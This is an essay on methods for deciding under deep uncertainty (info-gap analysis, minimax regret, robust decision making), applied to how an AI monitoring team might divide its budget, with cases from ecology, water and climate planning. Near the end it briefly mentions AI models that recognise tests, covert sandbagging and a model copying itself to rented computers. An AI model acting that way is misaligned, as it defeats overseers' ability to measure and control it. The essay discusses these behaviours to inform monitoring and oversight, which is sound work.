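Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties in robustness, and the team has such a tie at *r* = 5. Any plan that gives the speculative failure up to a sixth of the budget averts at least 5 whatever *p* is. The most opportune of these plans gives it exactly a sixth and averts 9.2 if *p* is 0.05, compared with 6 for watching only the familiar failure.

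A high *p* is a strange sort of windfall, because people suffer more even though monitoring also averts more. If the team instead measures the loss people still suffer, a low *p* is the windfall. Keeping that loss down to 15 then requires an error of 0.55 if the team watches only the familiar failure, and 0.7 if it watches only the speculative one. The familiar failure needs the smaller error, so it becomes the more opportune target.

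### A cap on the remaining loss

Changing the measure also reverses the recommendation about robustness. Suppose the team requires the expected loss suffered to stay at or below 40. The danger is now that *p* is higher than the estimate, and the robustness of a split is

$$\frac{14+4d}{20-10d}$$

Robustness is 0.7 for watching only the familiar failure and 1.8 for watching only the speculative one. The first plan breaks the cap if *p* exceeds 0.034. The second breaks it only if *p* exceeds 0.056, which is outside the range the team considers possible. Tightening the cap doesn't reverse the order, because the estimate of 0.02 is already above the break-even value of 0.012, and higher values strengthen the case for watching the speculative failure.

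A team might reasonably want both to avert a guaranteed 5 of loss and to cap the remaining loss at 40. One of Ben-Haim's methods for combining requirements gives a plan the robustness of whichever requirement would fail first. The best split then gives 23 percent to the speculative failure, and both requirements hold for errors of up to 84 percent in either direction. This is nearly the reverse of the minimax regret split, which gave the speculative failure 78 percent. Lowering the guarantee from 5 to 4 raises the speculative failure's share to 37 percent.

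So the requirement needs a justification, and it is hard to see where a monitoring team would get one. An engineer can require that a beam not break, but there is no obvious threshold for averted losses, since averting a loss of 5.1 isn't much better than averting 4.9. Sometimes an outside authority sets the figure. The government approved a gas project on Barrow Island, off Western Australia, on the condition that it have a surveillance programme with a detection power of 0.8 for invading animals and plants, according to *Design of the quarantine surveillance for non-indigenous species of invertebrates*. Nobody has given AI developers a comparable number for most failure modes, and OpenAI's standard for its safeguards doesn't contain one.

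### Alarms along a river

Requirements are easier to state for a single monitoring system than for a whole budget. A Technion (2026) course outline on the method lists environmental monitoring as one of two examples, and Ben-Haim works through a case in which a town will release waste into a river. The designer must choose how many measuring stations to build and what reading should set off the alarm. The requirement is that if no alarm sounds, the actual total contamination is below a limit.

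The difficulty is that a peak could lie between two stations that both give acceptable readings. How high the peak could be depends on how steeply contamination changes along the river, which nobody knows well. For *N* evenly spaced stations on a stretch of length *L*, with an alarm level *ρ*, an estimated maximum slope *s* and a limit *B*, the robustness is

$$\hat{h}=\frac{4(N-1)}{L^2 s}\,(B-L\rho)-1$$

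If *L* = 10, *s* = 1 and *B* = 30 (numbers invented for illustration), six stations with an alarm level of 2 have a robustness of 1, so the slope could be twice the estimate without excess contamination going unnoticed. With four stations, the robustness falls to 0.2. The designer can restore it to 1 by lowering the alarm level to 1.33, but this would probably cause more false alarms, which Ben-Haim treats as a separate requirement.

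A developer that tests a model at intervals during training has much the same problem, because a dangerous capability could appear between two tests. The developer can test more often or respond to weaker signs. To compare these choices using info-gap analysis, it needs an estimate of how fast capabilities grow and some idea of how wrong that estimate could be.

### Inspecting containers and islands

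Dividing an AI monitoring budget is most like planning port inspections or searches for invasive species, where people also have too many places to look and know little about the probabilities.

*Inspections to Avert Terrorism* (Moffitt, Stranlund and Field, 2005) studies how many incoming shipping containers to inspect when one might hold a terrorist weapon and nobody knows the probability. Inspecting more containers always lowers the risk of a successful attack, but the paper also counts the cost of inspections and finds that inspecting more does not necessarily increase robustness.

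As an invented example, suppose an attack through one of 100 similar containers would cause a loss of 1,000, and the port can accept a total expected cost of 20, including inspections. With no inspections, it can tolerate an attack probability of up to 0.02. If inspecting half the containers costs 15 and halves the chance that an attack succeeds, only 5 remains to cover an expected loss of 500 times the attack probability, so the port can tolerate a probability of only 0.01. An AI developer could face the same problem if extra monitoring took money from its response team.

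In a later study of invasive species at ports, *Robust detection protocols for uncertain introductions of invasive species*, Moffitt, Stranlund and Osteen (2008) looked for the inspection rule that keeps the expected loss acceptable over the widest range of uncertainty. They noted that real inspections generally ignored economic considerations. *Securing the Border from Invasives* uses the same approach to derive an alternative to the US government's agricultural quarantine inspections.

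In 2009, Davidovitch and colleagues compared two surveillance strategies for the coastal brown ant on Barrow Island. *Robustness of surveillance for biosecurity with detection uncertainty* describes a model in which trained staff look for this ant through planned sampling and untrained workers sometimes notice it by chance. The higher the minimum probability of detection required, the less error in the model a strategy can tolerate. AI developers also have both kinds of detection, since users and staff report odd behaviour that no test was designed to find. A plan that counts only the formal tests leaves out part of the protection, but it is hard to say how much to rely on chance reports.

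Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effective surveillance of invasive species using info-gap theory*, applied the method to the Asian house gecko on the same island. They used it to choose a population threshold that would keep the surveillance decision sound despite errors in the model. Thomas, Zheng and McKirdy address a problem even closer to the AI team's, which is how to divide one budget among quarantine at the border, surveillance behind it and eradication of whatever gets through. Quarantine and surveillance affect how much eradication costs and how often it works, so the shares can't be judged separately. At an AI company, tests and deployment monitoring affect incident response in the same way.

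### Where to look for a woodwasp

Two studies of *Sirex noctilio*, a woodwasp that attacks pine trees, describe in more detail the choice of where to look. The wasp had recently reached the northeastern United States and eastern Canada, and most of what people knew about it came from pine plantations in the southern hemisphere.

*Robustness of Risk Maps and Survey Networks to Knowledge Gaps* (Yemshanov, Koch and colleagues, 2010) compared three networks of about 1,000 survey points across the eastern United States. Each network had 500 points in its highest-priority areas and 300, 150 and 50 in the next three priority levels. The first gave priority to places with a high estimated risk of invasion within 30 years, the second followed an existing US Forest Service risk map, and the third gave priority to places where the risk estimate was most uncertain.

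The researchers then varied six inputs to their invasion model by up to 50 percent, including how far the wasp could jump to a new site and how susceptible the trees were. They measured how much the risk estimates at the survey points changed. Overall, the network that followed uncertainty was the most robust. In the northeast, it tolerated errors of about 45 percent before the estimates changed too much, compared with about 30 percent for the network that followed risk. In the southeast, the Forest Service network did slightly better when errors were large, so the ranking depended slightly on the researchers' requirements.

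Yemshanov and colleagues conclude that survey effort should follow uncertainty in the risk estimates more than the estimated risk itself. This may not suit a monitoring team, because the study set a requirement for the stability of the risk map and did not measure how many wasps each network would find or how much damage early detection would prevent. Early detection might prevent little damage in a place where the risk is very uncertain but there are few trees to lose.

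The researchers' warning about apparently safe places is more useful. Areas far inland had low estimated risk and seemed very robust, because the estimates barely moved when the inputs changed. But the model assumed that new wasps could enter the continent only through seaports, and changing its numbers by 50 percent could not reveal a route it left out. They say such areas may give false confidence and still need a minimum number of survey points. An AI team could make the same mistake by varying every probability in a threat model that is missing a path to harm.

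In a second 2010 study, *Detection capacity, information gaps and the design of surveillance programs*, Yemshanov, Koch and colleagues added inland entry points and a better measure of success. They simulated how long the wasp would be present at each place before a survey found it, and gave more credit for early finds in places with many vulnerable trees. They compared a robust strategy, which seeks dependable early detection, with an opportune one, which seeks surprising finds that teach people something about the pest.

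When knowledge was good, the robust strategy gave high priority to the expected front of the invasion. When knowledge had severe gaps, it gave high priority to only a few places, mostly near existing infestations. The opportune strategy spread effort more evenly as knowledge got worse. Combining the two strategies under severe gaps led to fairly uniform priorities across much of the southeastern pine forest. The researchers also found that improving the surveys' ability to detect the wasp could be as valuable as learning more about how it spreads.

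The shrinking area is a problem for AI monitoring. A team that demands dependable results while knowing little will fall back on monitoring failures it already understands, just as the team in the example watches the familiar failure when it needs to avert only 5. Adding opportuneness gives it some reason to search elsewhere. But the evidence for doing so is weak, because both woodwasp studies are simulations co-authored by Ben-Haim, and neither tested the designs against real detections.

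### Sniedovich's criticism

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap analysis for years. Part of the criticism is that it isn't new. According to Sniedovich, the method is a case of maximin, the worst-case rule. To see why, imagine that the team chooses both a split *d* and a width *h*, after which Nature picks the most awkward *p* in the set for that width, *U*(*h*). The team scores *h* if the plan still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. The best score it can guarantee for a given split is that split's robustness:

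$$\hat{h}(d,r)=\max_{h}\;\min_{p\in U(h)}\begin{cases}h & \text{if } A(d,p)\ge r\\ 0 & \text{if } A(d,p)<r\end{cases}$$

*A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that the robustness measure is the same as the "radius of stability", an established measure of how far one can move from a given point before a system stops behaving acceptably.

The more serious criticism is that the analysis is local. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, calls it incautious to use a radius of stability as protection against severe uncertainty. The search starts at the best estimate and stops at the first failure, so it never examines what happens further away. But under severe uncertainty, the estimate is probably poor and the truth may well be far from it. An option that fails in a small region near the estimate but does well everywhere else would still get a low score.

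Ben-Haim replies that the two methods answer different questions. An analyst using maximin asks how bad the worst case is, and so has to know what it is. An analyst using info-gap analysis asks how wrong a model can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, which makes sense even if nobody can put a limit on the error. Climate scientists, for example, have many long-range models but may be unable to agree on how wrong they could be. Ben-Haim also rejects the word "local" as a description of info-gap analysis. If robustness is small, people should have confidence only near the estimate, but if it is large, they can have confidence over a wide area.

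The dispute continues. *Review 2-2022* (2022), a review of one of Ben-Haim's later chapters, appeared on a website headed "The rise and rise of voodoo decision making".

Sniedovich seems right that info-gap analysis is mathematically a form of maximin, but it can still be useful. The formula above leads to different recommendations from ordinary maximin because the team supplies a requirement instead of a worst case. Whether the poor estimate matters depends on how many things are uncertain.

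In the two-failure example, only *p* is uncertain, and its estimate has little effect on the ranking. An even split averts at least 5 if *p* is at least 0.008, while watching only the speculative failure does so if *p* is at least 0.01. The even split is therefore more robust for any estimate at which both plans meet the requirement. Raising the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03 increases the even split's robustness score from 0.6 to 0.73 and the other plan's from 0.5 to 0.67, so the even split still ranks first.

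Suppose the team has to choose between two speculative failures, each with a loss of 1,000, and again needs to avert 5. The failure it watches must have a probability of at least 0.01. If the estimates are 0.02 and 0.016, the robustness scores are 0.5 and 0.375, so the team watches the first. Swapping the estimates would reverse the choice, because the scores rank the failures in the same order as the estimates, which are the least trustworthy information the team has. The team could let the set widen more slowly for the estimate it trusts more. If it thought errors in the second estimate would be half as large, the second failure's score would be 0.75 and the team would watch that one instead. But this requires a judgement about the estimates' relative reliability. Yemshanov and colleagues had no such information in their first study and treated all six inputs alike.

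Ben-Haim's reply also leaves open how high a robustness score has to be. A score of 0.5 means only that a plan still meets its goal if *p* is as low as half the estimate. Published probabilities of AI failures often differ by a factor of ten or more. If *p* were a tenth of the team's estimate, only plans that gave the speculative failure 20 percent or less would still avert 5. To decide whether a score is high enough, the team needs some idea of how wrong its estimate could be, which is close to the question about bounds that the method was supposed to avoid.

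### Is good enough a sensible aim?

Choosing the option that is most robustly good enough is called *robust satisficing*. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for meeting a requirement instead of seeking the best possible result. Lempert and colleagues use a version of robust satisficing outside info-gap analysis, in robust decision making.

One argument for info-gap analysis is that it can give the best chance of success even when nobody knows the probabilities. In Ben-Haim's simplest case, one option has a known result and the other doesn't. If the known result is good enough, that option is certain to succeed. If it isn't, the other option is at least as likely to succeed. The familiar failure is the option with the known result, because watching it averts 6 whatever *p* is. A team should therefore watch it if it needs to avert 5, but not if it needs to avert 7.

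The argument also applies to the other two plans in the table. If the team needs 7, an even split succeeds when *p* is at least 0.016, and watching only the speculative failure succeeds when *p* is at least 0.014. Every value of *p* that makes the even split succeed also makes watching only the speculative failure succeed, so the second plan is at least as likely to work, whatever probabilities are assigned to those values. Ben-Haim says this link between robustness and probability holds in many situations but not all. It fails for the two speculative failures above, where the more robust choice could easily be less likely to succeed.

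*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) takes robust satisficing seriously as a rule for long-term policy but raises two challenges. The first is that the rule may seem plausible only because people are implicitly using probabilities. For example, a team might call a plan robust because it works in most of the possible states. If the team needs to avert 7, watching only the speculative failure works in about 73 percent of the range for *p* on a linear scale, but in only about a third of it on a logarithmic scale. To say that the plan works in "most" states, the team has to decide how much each part of the range counts, which is hard to distinguish from assigning it a probability.

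The other challenge is to justify settling for a good-enough result. Someone who cares about robustness could still seek the best result, for example by choosing the plan with the smallest possible regret. A team that only wants to avert 5 would treat a plan that averts 5 and one that averts 25 as equally good, even though the difference matters to the people protected.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider reasons for robust satisficing from decision theory and voting theory, and use them to choose among versions of the rule. We can picture the voting idea by treating each possible value of *p* as a voter who approves every plan that is good enough at that value. If the team needs 5, every voter approves of watching only the familiar failure, but if it needs 7, none does. This is a fair way to choose if the voters' preferences amount to no more than yes or no. In the monitoring example they also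 differ in strength, because the voter at 0.05 stands to lose 19 if the team ignores the speculative failure, while the voter at 0.001 stands to lose only 5.5 if the team ignores the familiar one.

Satisficing makes most sense when missing a threshold has consequences of its own. A company might lose its licence if detection fell below a legal minimum, or have to shut a service down if losses passed some limit. Without such a threshold, preventing more harm is better, so a team that settles for good enough needs another reason, such as having no usable figures for how much better the alternatives are.

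### When no estimate is credible

The estimate of 0.02 was an assumption, and nothing in the team's evidence picks out that number from the rest of its range.

When only one quantity is uncertain, the team can skip the estimate and the robustness score and report the values of *p* for which each plan meets a requirement. For example, watching only the speculative failure averts a loss of at least 5 if *p* is 0.01 or more, and keeps the remaining loss below 40 if *p* is less than 0.056. People who disagree about *p* can all use these figures. This applies the breakeven analysis that Sunstein recommends to regulators to a requirement, and it keeps the argument from relying heavily on a made-up estimate.

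Info-gap analysis is harder to defend when a team compares several speculative failures and has no credible probability estimate for any of them. The team could repeat the analysis from widely separated starting estimates and trust only the rankings that stay the same. But the ranking of the two speculative failures would change with the starting estimates, since each could have a probability anywhere from 0.001 to 0.05. A team that used the scores to choose between them would be relying on arbitrary starting guesses, however precise the scores looked.

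## What did climate and water planners find when they compared the methods?

Info-gap analysis does little to help a team choose between several speculative failures, because its ranking depends on the starting estimates. Climate and water planners have a similar problem, since nobody knows how much rain will fall on southern England in 2060 or how badly three degrees of warming would hurt the world economy. Some of them use *robust decision making*, in which analysts test a plan against many possible futures without needing a best estimate. A few research groups have run two or more methods on the same problem, which shows how much the choice of method matters.

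### How robust decision making works

An analyst using robust decision making starts from a plan and asks what would make it fail. The work goes round in a loop:

1. Planners propose one or more plans, often including the one already in place.
2. A computer model simulates each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
3. The analyst searches the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
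4. The planners revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and the analyst tests it again.

People don't have to agree on how likely each future is before the simulation starts, so those with different expectations can study the same results. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), which uses the method to find a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, calls this process "deliberation with analysis". It aims to manage uncertainty through the choice of action, without relying on science to remove it all first. Workman et al. (2021) recommend the method because the usual climate models neglect deep uncertainty and disagreements about values. They argue that, as a result, modelled scenarios with less than 2°C of warming depend overwhelmingly on large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

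The monitoring example can show how the loop works if a second quantity is uncertain. In the example so far, spending the full budget on the speculative failure averts half of its expected loss. Suppose instead that it averts a fraction *e*, anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5. The team proposes to spend the full budget on this failure and needs to avert an expected loss of at least 5. The plan averts 1,000*pe*, so it falls short whenever *pe* is below 0.005.

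If a computer tries evenly spaced values of *p* and *e*, the plan falls short in about 46 percent of the futures. It always falls short when *p* is below 0.01 or *e* is below 0.1, which accounts for about three fifths of the shortfalls. In the rest, both values are mediocre. For example, the plan averts only 4 if *p* is 0.02 and *e* is 0.2.

The team could then revise the plan to give the speculative failure only a sixth of the budget, as in the info-gap example. This guarantees the required 5, but in the best future the new plan averts only 9.2, compared with 25 for the original. If the team thinks that is too much to give up, it proposes a third plan and repeats the process.

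The 46 percent figure depends on how the computer spaces the values, so it is not the probability that the first plan will fail. Spacing them by equal ratios instead of equal steps raises the figure to 86 percent. An analyst can still use the runs to find a plan's weak points, since the conditions that always cause failure are the same under both spacings. Choosing the plan that works in the most futures is harder to defend because, as Mogensen and Thorstad worry, counting futures may implicitly assign them probabilities.

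### Emissions with a possible threshold

In *Robust climate policies under uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) compared robust decision making with info-gap analysis. Lempert had helped develop the first method, and Hall had published several papers using the second. They applied both to choosing a path for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might have a threshold beyond which it responds abruptly. Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, but people may learn more about it in time to change course.

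The researchers simulated the paths with a modified version of DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that the economist William Nordhaus first published in 1992. DICE combines a standard model of economic growth with a simplified climate model, as Cai (2025) explains in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*. Emissions warm the climate, and the warming destroys some of the world's output. In each period, a planner chooses how much people consume and how much to cut emissions, aiming to maximize total welfare over time.

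Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. They attributed the differences to how the methods order the analysis, treat gains and losses, and use imprecise information about probabilities. In their view, neither method ranks the options strictly, and both mainly show decision makers what they would have to give up for more robustness.

Sniedovich criticised a draft of the paper in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). He pointed out that Ben-Haim's own books tell readers to prefer the more robust option, so info-gap analysis does rank options once someone has set a requirement. He also noted that the draft compared only four strategies under 2,662 combinations of uncertain values. A computer could check all 10,648 results, so he saw no reason to search outwards from an estimate. His objection seems right for a problem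 of that size, though many planning problems are too large to check completely.

The review also describes a 2009 version of info-gap analysis, in which Hall and a co-author added the assumption that values become less likely the further they are from the best estimate. This assumption would justify starting the search at the estimate, but it is a judgement about probability, which info-gap analysis is supposed to avoid. A monitoring team could reasonably make the assumption about a familiar failure with good records, but has no basis for making it about *p*.

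### Water for London and Sussex

Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013) compared the same two methods on plans to expand London's water supply, with river flows, demand and energy prices all uncertain. The methods disagreed more this time. *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management* (Roach, Kapelan and colleagues, 2016) reports that they selected different plans as the best.

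The way an analyst combines the uncertainties may explain some of the difference. An info-gap analyst might make every condition worse together, with 10 percent less river water and 10 percent more demand, then 20 percent for each. As Roach and colleagues point out, this leaves out many combinations. If a plan fails when both conditions get somewhat worse, the analysis doesn't count its ability to cope with a severe drought while demand stays flat. Robust decision making can include such uneven combinations because the analyst samples more widely.

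Roach and colleagues compared info-gap analysis with *robust optimisation*, in which a computer generates many plans and looks for those that cannot become more robust without costing more. Their case was Sussex North, a dry part of south-east England whose water comes mainly from two rivers, underground sources, a reservoir and a neighbouring region. They asked which new works to build over 50 years, and when. The options included building reservoirs and desalination plants and reusing treated sewage.

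The researchers combined 72 possible sequences of river flow with four forecasts of demand, making 288 futures, and simulated the system day by day in each. To score a plan, they multiplied the share of days with a water deficit by the total volume of water missing, in millions of litres. The plan succeeded if this score was no higher than the existing system would have had over the previous 50 years. That system would have had deficits on 20 days out of 18,263, with 388 million litres missing in total, so the limit was

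$$\frac{20}{18{,}263}\times 388 \approx 0.425$$

For robust optimisation, the researchers measured a plan's robustness as the share of all 288 futures in which it succeeded. This is a *global* measure because every future counts. For info-gap, they used a *local* measure. They ranked the futures by severity, started from the middle of the ranking, and moved to neighbouring futures for as long as the plan succeeded. They counted only the successes they reached this way.

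The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness. Under the local measure, a planner had to spend more than £60 million to score just 2 percent, and no cost-effective plan scored between 20 and 60 percent. Roach and colleagues call the cause "blocking". Suppose one future has its worst drought early, and another has a more severe drought much later. A plan that adds water late fails in the first future, which ranks as milder. The search stops there, so it never reaches the second future, where the plan would have succeeded.

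Blocking also changed what the planners would build. At the start, the info-gap plans regularly included a large reservoir that would supply 26 million litres a day and cost £47.8 million. The robust optimisation plans tended to start with sewage reuse, which would supply 19 million litres a day for £36.7 million, and add underground storage or a new river intake later.

The higher cost comes partly from how the plans are scored. The local search can only undercount a plan's successes, so the plan's local score is never higher than its global score. A plan that scores 60 percent locally might succeed in 80 percent of the futures. The comparison therefore shows that a planner who insists on a given local score will often buy more protection than the score indicates, but it doesn't show that info-gap analysis wastes money.

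The recommended plans, especially those with high scores, hardly changed when Roach and colleagues started the search from milder or more severe futures, so Sniedovich's objection about poor starting estimates mattered little in their study. A plan that succeeds across most of the 288 futures will usually cover all three starting points. But all the river flows came from 11 climate projections that assumed the same medium path for emissions, and the researchers acknowledge that the starting point could matter much more if the range of futures were wider.

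The two methods also agreed on a good deal. Under either method, every cost-effective plan that scored above 60 percent included a new intake on the River Arun and a pipeline to refill the existing reservoir in winter. The local water company had already built the intake by 2015 and was planning the pipeline. Both methods led to plans with more new water early on than the company's own plan. Water companies in England had been planning for a single best estimate of supply and demand, plus a safety margin. Testing many futures seems to have mattered more to the size of the early investment than the choice of method did.

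### A hundred climate-economy models

The Sussex study fed all its uncertainties into one model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) treated the model itself as uncertain. It combined five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions, and five models of the damage from warming, which gave 100 model structures.

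For each structure, the researchers calculated the emissions path that would give the highest expected welfare if that structure were correct. They then tested all 100 paths in all 100 structures. They averaged over the uncertain numbers within each structure, which had probability distributions, but gave the structures themselves no probabilities. They chose the path whose largest regret across the structures was smallest.

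That path cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050 and then removes more than people emit. Warming peaks at 2.2°C on average, with a range of 1.8 to 2.6°C depending on which structure is correct. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and structure, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C. Rennels and colleagues also treated the 100 structures as equally likely and calculated the path with the highest expected welfare, which reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later.

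The minimax regret path cuts emissions so quickly because cutting too little can be much worse than cutting too much. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best path causes roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. Most of the very high regrets come from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth instead of destroying part of a single year's output. The asymmetry is milder in the monitoring example, where the largest regret is 19 for neglecting the speculative failure and 5.5 for neglecting the familiar one.

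Rennels and colleagues also tried a second rule, which picks the path with the smallest average regret. It gave nearly the same path until 2050, and they took this as a sign that the result doesn't depend much on the form of regret. But minimising average regret is another way of maximising expected value. If *W*(*x*, *s*) is the welfare from path *x* in structure *s*, and *W*\*(*s*) is the best possible welfare in that structure, then

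$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{s}\left[W^*(s)-W(x,s)\right]=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{s}W^*(s)-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{s}W(x,s)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every path, so the path with the smallest average regret also has the highest average welfare. Someone maximising expected value would choose this path if all the structures were equally likely.

When expected value and minimax regret were applied to the same 100 paths, they gave almost identical results until 2050. The expected-value path that decarbonises decades later came from a separate calculation that covered all feasible paths. At least some of the thirty-year gap therefore seems to come from the different sets of options rather than the decision rule. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have to search all feasible paths for the one with the lowest maximum regret.

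The list of options similarly limits the monitoring team. At any value of *p* other than 0.012, the best plan devotes all monitoring to one failure, so a team that listed only such plans would never find the 78/22 split.

The study also leaves out learning, since each path is fixed at the start. A planner who can speed up or slow down after seeing the damage has less to regret from an early mistake if it is reversible.

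### Why the results differ

McPhail and colleagues (2018) explain in *Robustness Metrics* why measures of robustness sometimes rank the same options differently. To calculate a measure, an analyst decides what to record in each future (a result, a regret, or whether the plan met a target), which futures to count, and how to combine them. Measures that share most of these choices usually give similar rankings. Rennels and colleagues cite this work as finding that measures based on regret tend to agree with each other, and they expect larger changes from measures based on meeting a target.

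This table shows the scores for three of the monitoring team's plans in the five states from the first section, where *p* is 0.001, 0.005, 0.012, 0.02 and 0.05.

| Measure | All on the familiar failure | Even split | All on the speculative failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss averted | 6 | 7.4 | **8.8** |
| Smallest loss averted | **6** | 3.25 | 0.5 |
| Largest regret | 19 | 9.5 | **5.5** |
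| States where the plan averts at least 5 | **5** | 3 | 3 |
| States where the plan averts at least 7 | 0 | **2** | **2** |

The best score in each row is in bold. Watching the speculative failure scores best on the average and the largest regret, while watching the familiar one scores best on the smallest loss averted and the lower target. The result depends on the measure because watching only the familiar failure averts the most loss when *p* is low, and watching only the speculative one averts the most when *p* is high. If the speculative loss were 100,000 instead of 1,000, watching only that failure would avert the most in every state, and no other plan would score better on any measure.

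The planning studies differ in much the same way:

| Problem | Methods compared | Result | What probably caused the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions with a threshold | Robust decision making, info-gap | Similar but not identical advice | Treatment of gains and of rough probabilities |
| Water for London | Robust decision making, info-gap | Different best plans | Which combinations of conditions counted |
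| Water for Sussex | Info-gap, robust optimisation | Same core works, but a larger first investment under info-gap | Local or global counting of successes |
| 100 climate-economy models | Minimax regret, expected value | Zero emissions nearly thirty years apart | Lasting damage to growth, and the list of paths |

In every row, the cause is at least partly a choice an analyst made before applying any rule, such as which futures or options to include. So a group is probably using its time badly if it debates minimax regret and info-gap analysis for a month but lets one analyst write the list of futures in an afternoon.

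These studies all compare recommendations inside a simulation, so none of them shows which method leads to better results in the real world. It will be decades, for example, before anyone knows whether Sussex needed the reservoir.

### What carries over to AI

The water planners had a model they could trust for most purposes. They knew how much water a reservoir held and how water flows, and they had fifty years of records showing how often the system ran short. No such model links a test of an AI system to the harm that the test prevents. The claim that a full budget averts half of the speculative loss is an assumption, and running 10,000 simulations based on it would not provide evidence for it.

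Climate economists are in between, because the physical part of their models is fairly well constrained but the economic part is much weaker. Cai reports that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the surface by about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The top of that range is 1.6 times the bottom, whereas the team's range for *p* spans a factor of 50. On the economic side, the original damage formula in DICE gives implausibly little damage at high temperatures, so one suggested change would have 6°C of warming destroy half of the world's output.

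Physical and economic limits also help people notice when a model has gone wrong. One of the damage models that Rennels and colleagues used lets warming speed up economic growth in cold countries. When they ran it for centuries, countries such as Mongolia, Iceland and Finland could become thousands of times richer than they would have been without warming. The researchers judged this unreasonable and capped the gain at 500 percent. A simulation of AI research could easily produce similar runaway growth if AI systems speed up the work of building better ones, but informed people would disagree about whether that result was a fault in the model or a correct forecast.

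Success is also harder to measure. A water company can count the days on which its reservoir fell too low. If a speculative AI failure doesn't happen, nobody can tell from that alone whether monitoring prevented it or it was never going to happen.

The most fundamental difference is that attackers respond to being watched, and some AI models may too, whereas rivers don't. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a criminal group will try to cause a loss of 100 by one of two routes, and 90 percent of past attempts used the first. Spending the full budget on watching one route stops half of the attempts on it, and spending half the budget stops a quarter. A simulation based on past behaviour would put the loss averted at 0.5 × 100 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 22.5, for watching only the first route, and at 12.5 for splitting the budget evenly. But if the group notices and switches to the second route, watching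 only the first averts nothing, while the even split still averts 12.5.

Economists know this problem from policy models. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that a tax on low-quality AI content would change which technologies companies develop, so a policy based on today's technology would become unreliable. For unquantifiable uncertainty, it recommends a form of maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case expected result across several probability distributions. Maximin is easier to justify for AI monitoring than for weather planning, because a monitoring team facing criminals has a real opponent.

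An AI model that behaves differently when tested causes a similar difficulty. The team's simulation of how well its test works would rely on data from a model that may have recognised the test. OpenAI's trouble catching covert sandbagging suggests this could affect real results.

The search for conditions that would make a plan fail carries over to AI better than the robustness scores. A team can run that search on a very simple model, provided it presents the inputs as assumptions. In the example with *p* and *e*, the search showed that the first plan depends on both quantities. Nobody can measure *p*, but the team could learn something about *e* by planting known dangerous behaviour in a test model and counting how often the monitor catches it. A score such as "works in 70 percent of futures" would mean much less, because there is no agreed set of futures for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence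 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly advises using forecasts to structure scenarios, not as single numbers to optimise around.

### Has anyone tried it for AI?

Max Reddel has made the most detailed proposal for using these methods in AI governance. *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, based on a 2022 talk, introduces the methods, and *Rebooting AI Governance* describes how to apply them. Reddel would start with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow their own rules and respond to each other. The actors would include AI developers, regulators, members of the public and perhaps AI systems. Such a model could in principle represent attackers who switch routes, which a model with fixed probabilities cannot.

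The analyst would then list the uncertainties, the available policies, the relationships between them, and the outcomes that people care about. A computer would look for futures with bad outcomes and search for policies that do well in them. It would keep each policy that no other policy could beat on one outcome without doing worse on another, and retest those policies in tens of thousands of other futures. Reddel wants analysts to present the surviving policies and their trade-offs to decision makers, without choosing one for them.

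Reddel sketches two applications, to fairness in AI and to existential risk, and describes both as rough and preliminary. Both leave out the hard part, which is the rules an agent-based model needs for how a company responds to a competitor's release or how a government responds to a warning. A modeller has to take these rules from evidence or make them up. Reddel warns against building on DICE because it assumes rational actors with perfect foresight and might leave out surprise and panic. But a model with more realistic actors has more rules that nobody has checked, and running it in more futures would test only the numbers in those rules.

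Others have proposed or started similar work. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* suggests building a shared software model of the parts of the problem that interest many research groups. In *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, Jonas, Echo and colleagues announced a simulation tool for AI policy. RAND has used people instead of software, and Girven reports 52 sessions over about a year in which policymakers, researchers and executives played through one of nine crises involving advanced AI. Such games can reveal responses that modellers would not have thought to include, but 52 sessions are far too few to explore thousands of futures.

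Nobody appears to have published a full analysis of this kind for AI, with a simulation model, a large set of futures and a comparison of decision rules. The closest is a pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which uses ratings instead of a simulation to assess which abilities a government should have ready for an AI crisis. The pilot is more about response than detection, but monitoring only prevents harm if someone responds to what it finds.

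Mengesha and colleagues argue that working out what a government would need in a crisis is easier than ranking crises by likelihood. If a model copied itself to rented computers, for example, officials would need to know who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal power would let them shut it down. The researchers considered four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they chose eight scenarios, one for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. They did this to avoid a lopsided list like the one from an earlier US exercise, in which 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism.

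The researchers then rated how well each government capability would work in each scenario, whether it had a substitute, and what harm it might do to others. They applied five decision rules to these ratings to rank the capabilities. One rule counted the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects, another counted only those in which it would stop the crisis outright, and a third considered only the worst scenarios. Most rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this holds up, governments could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

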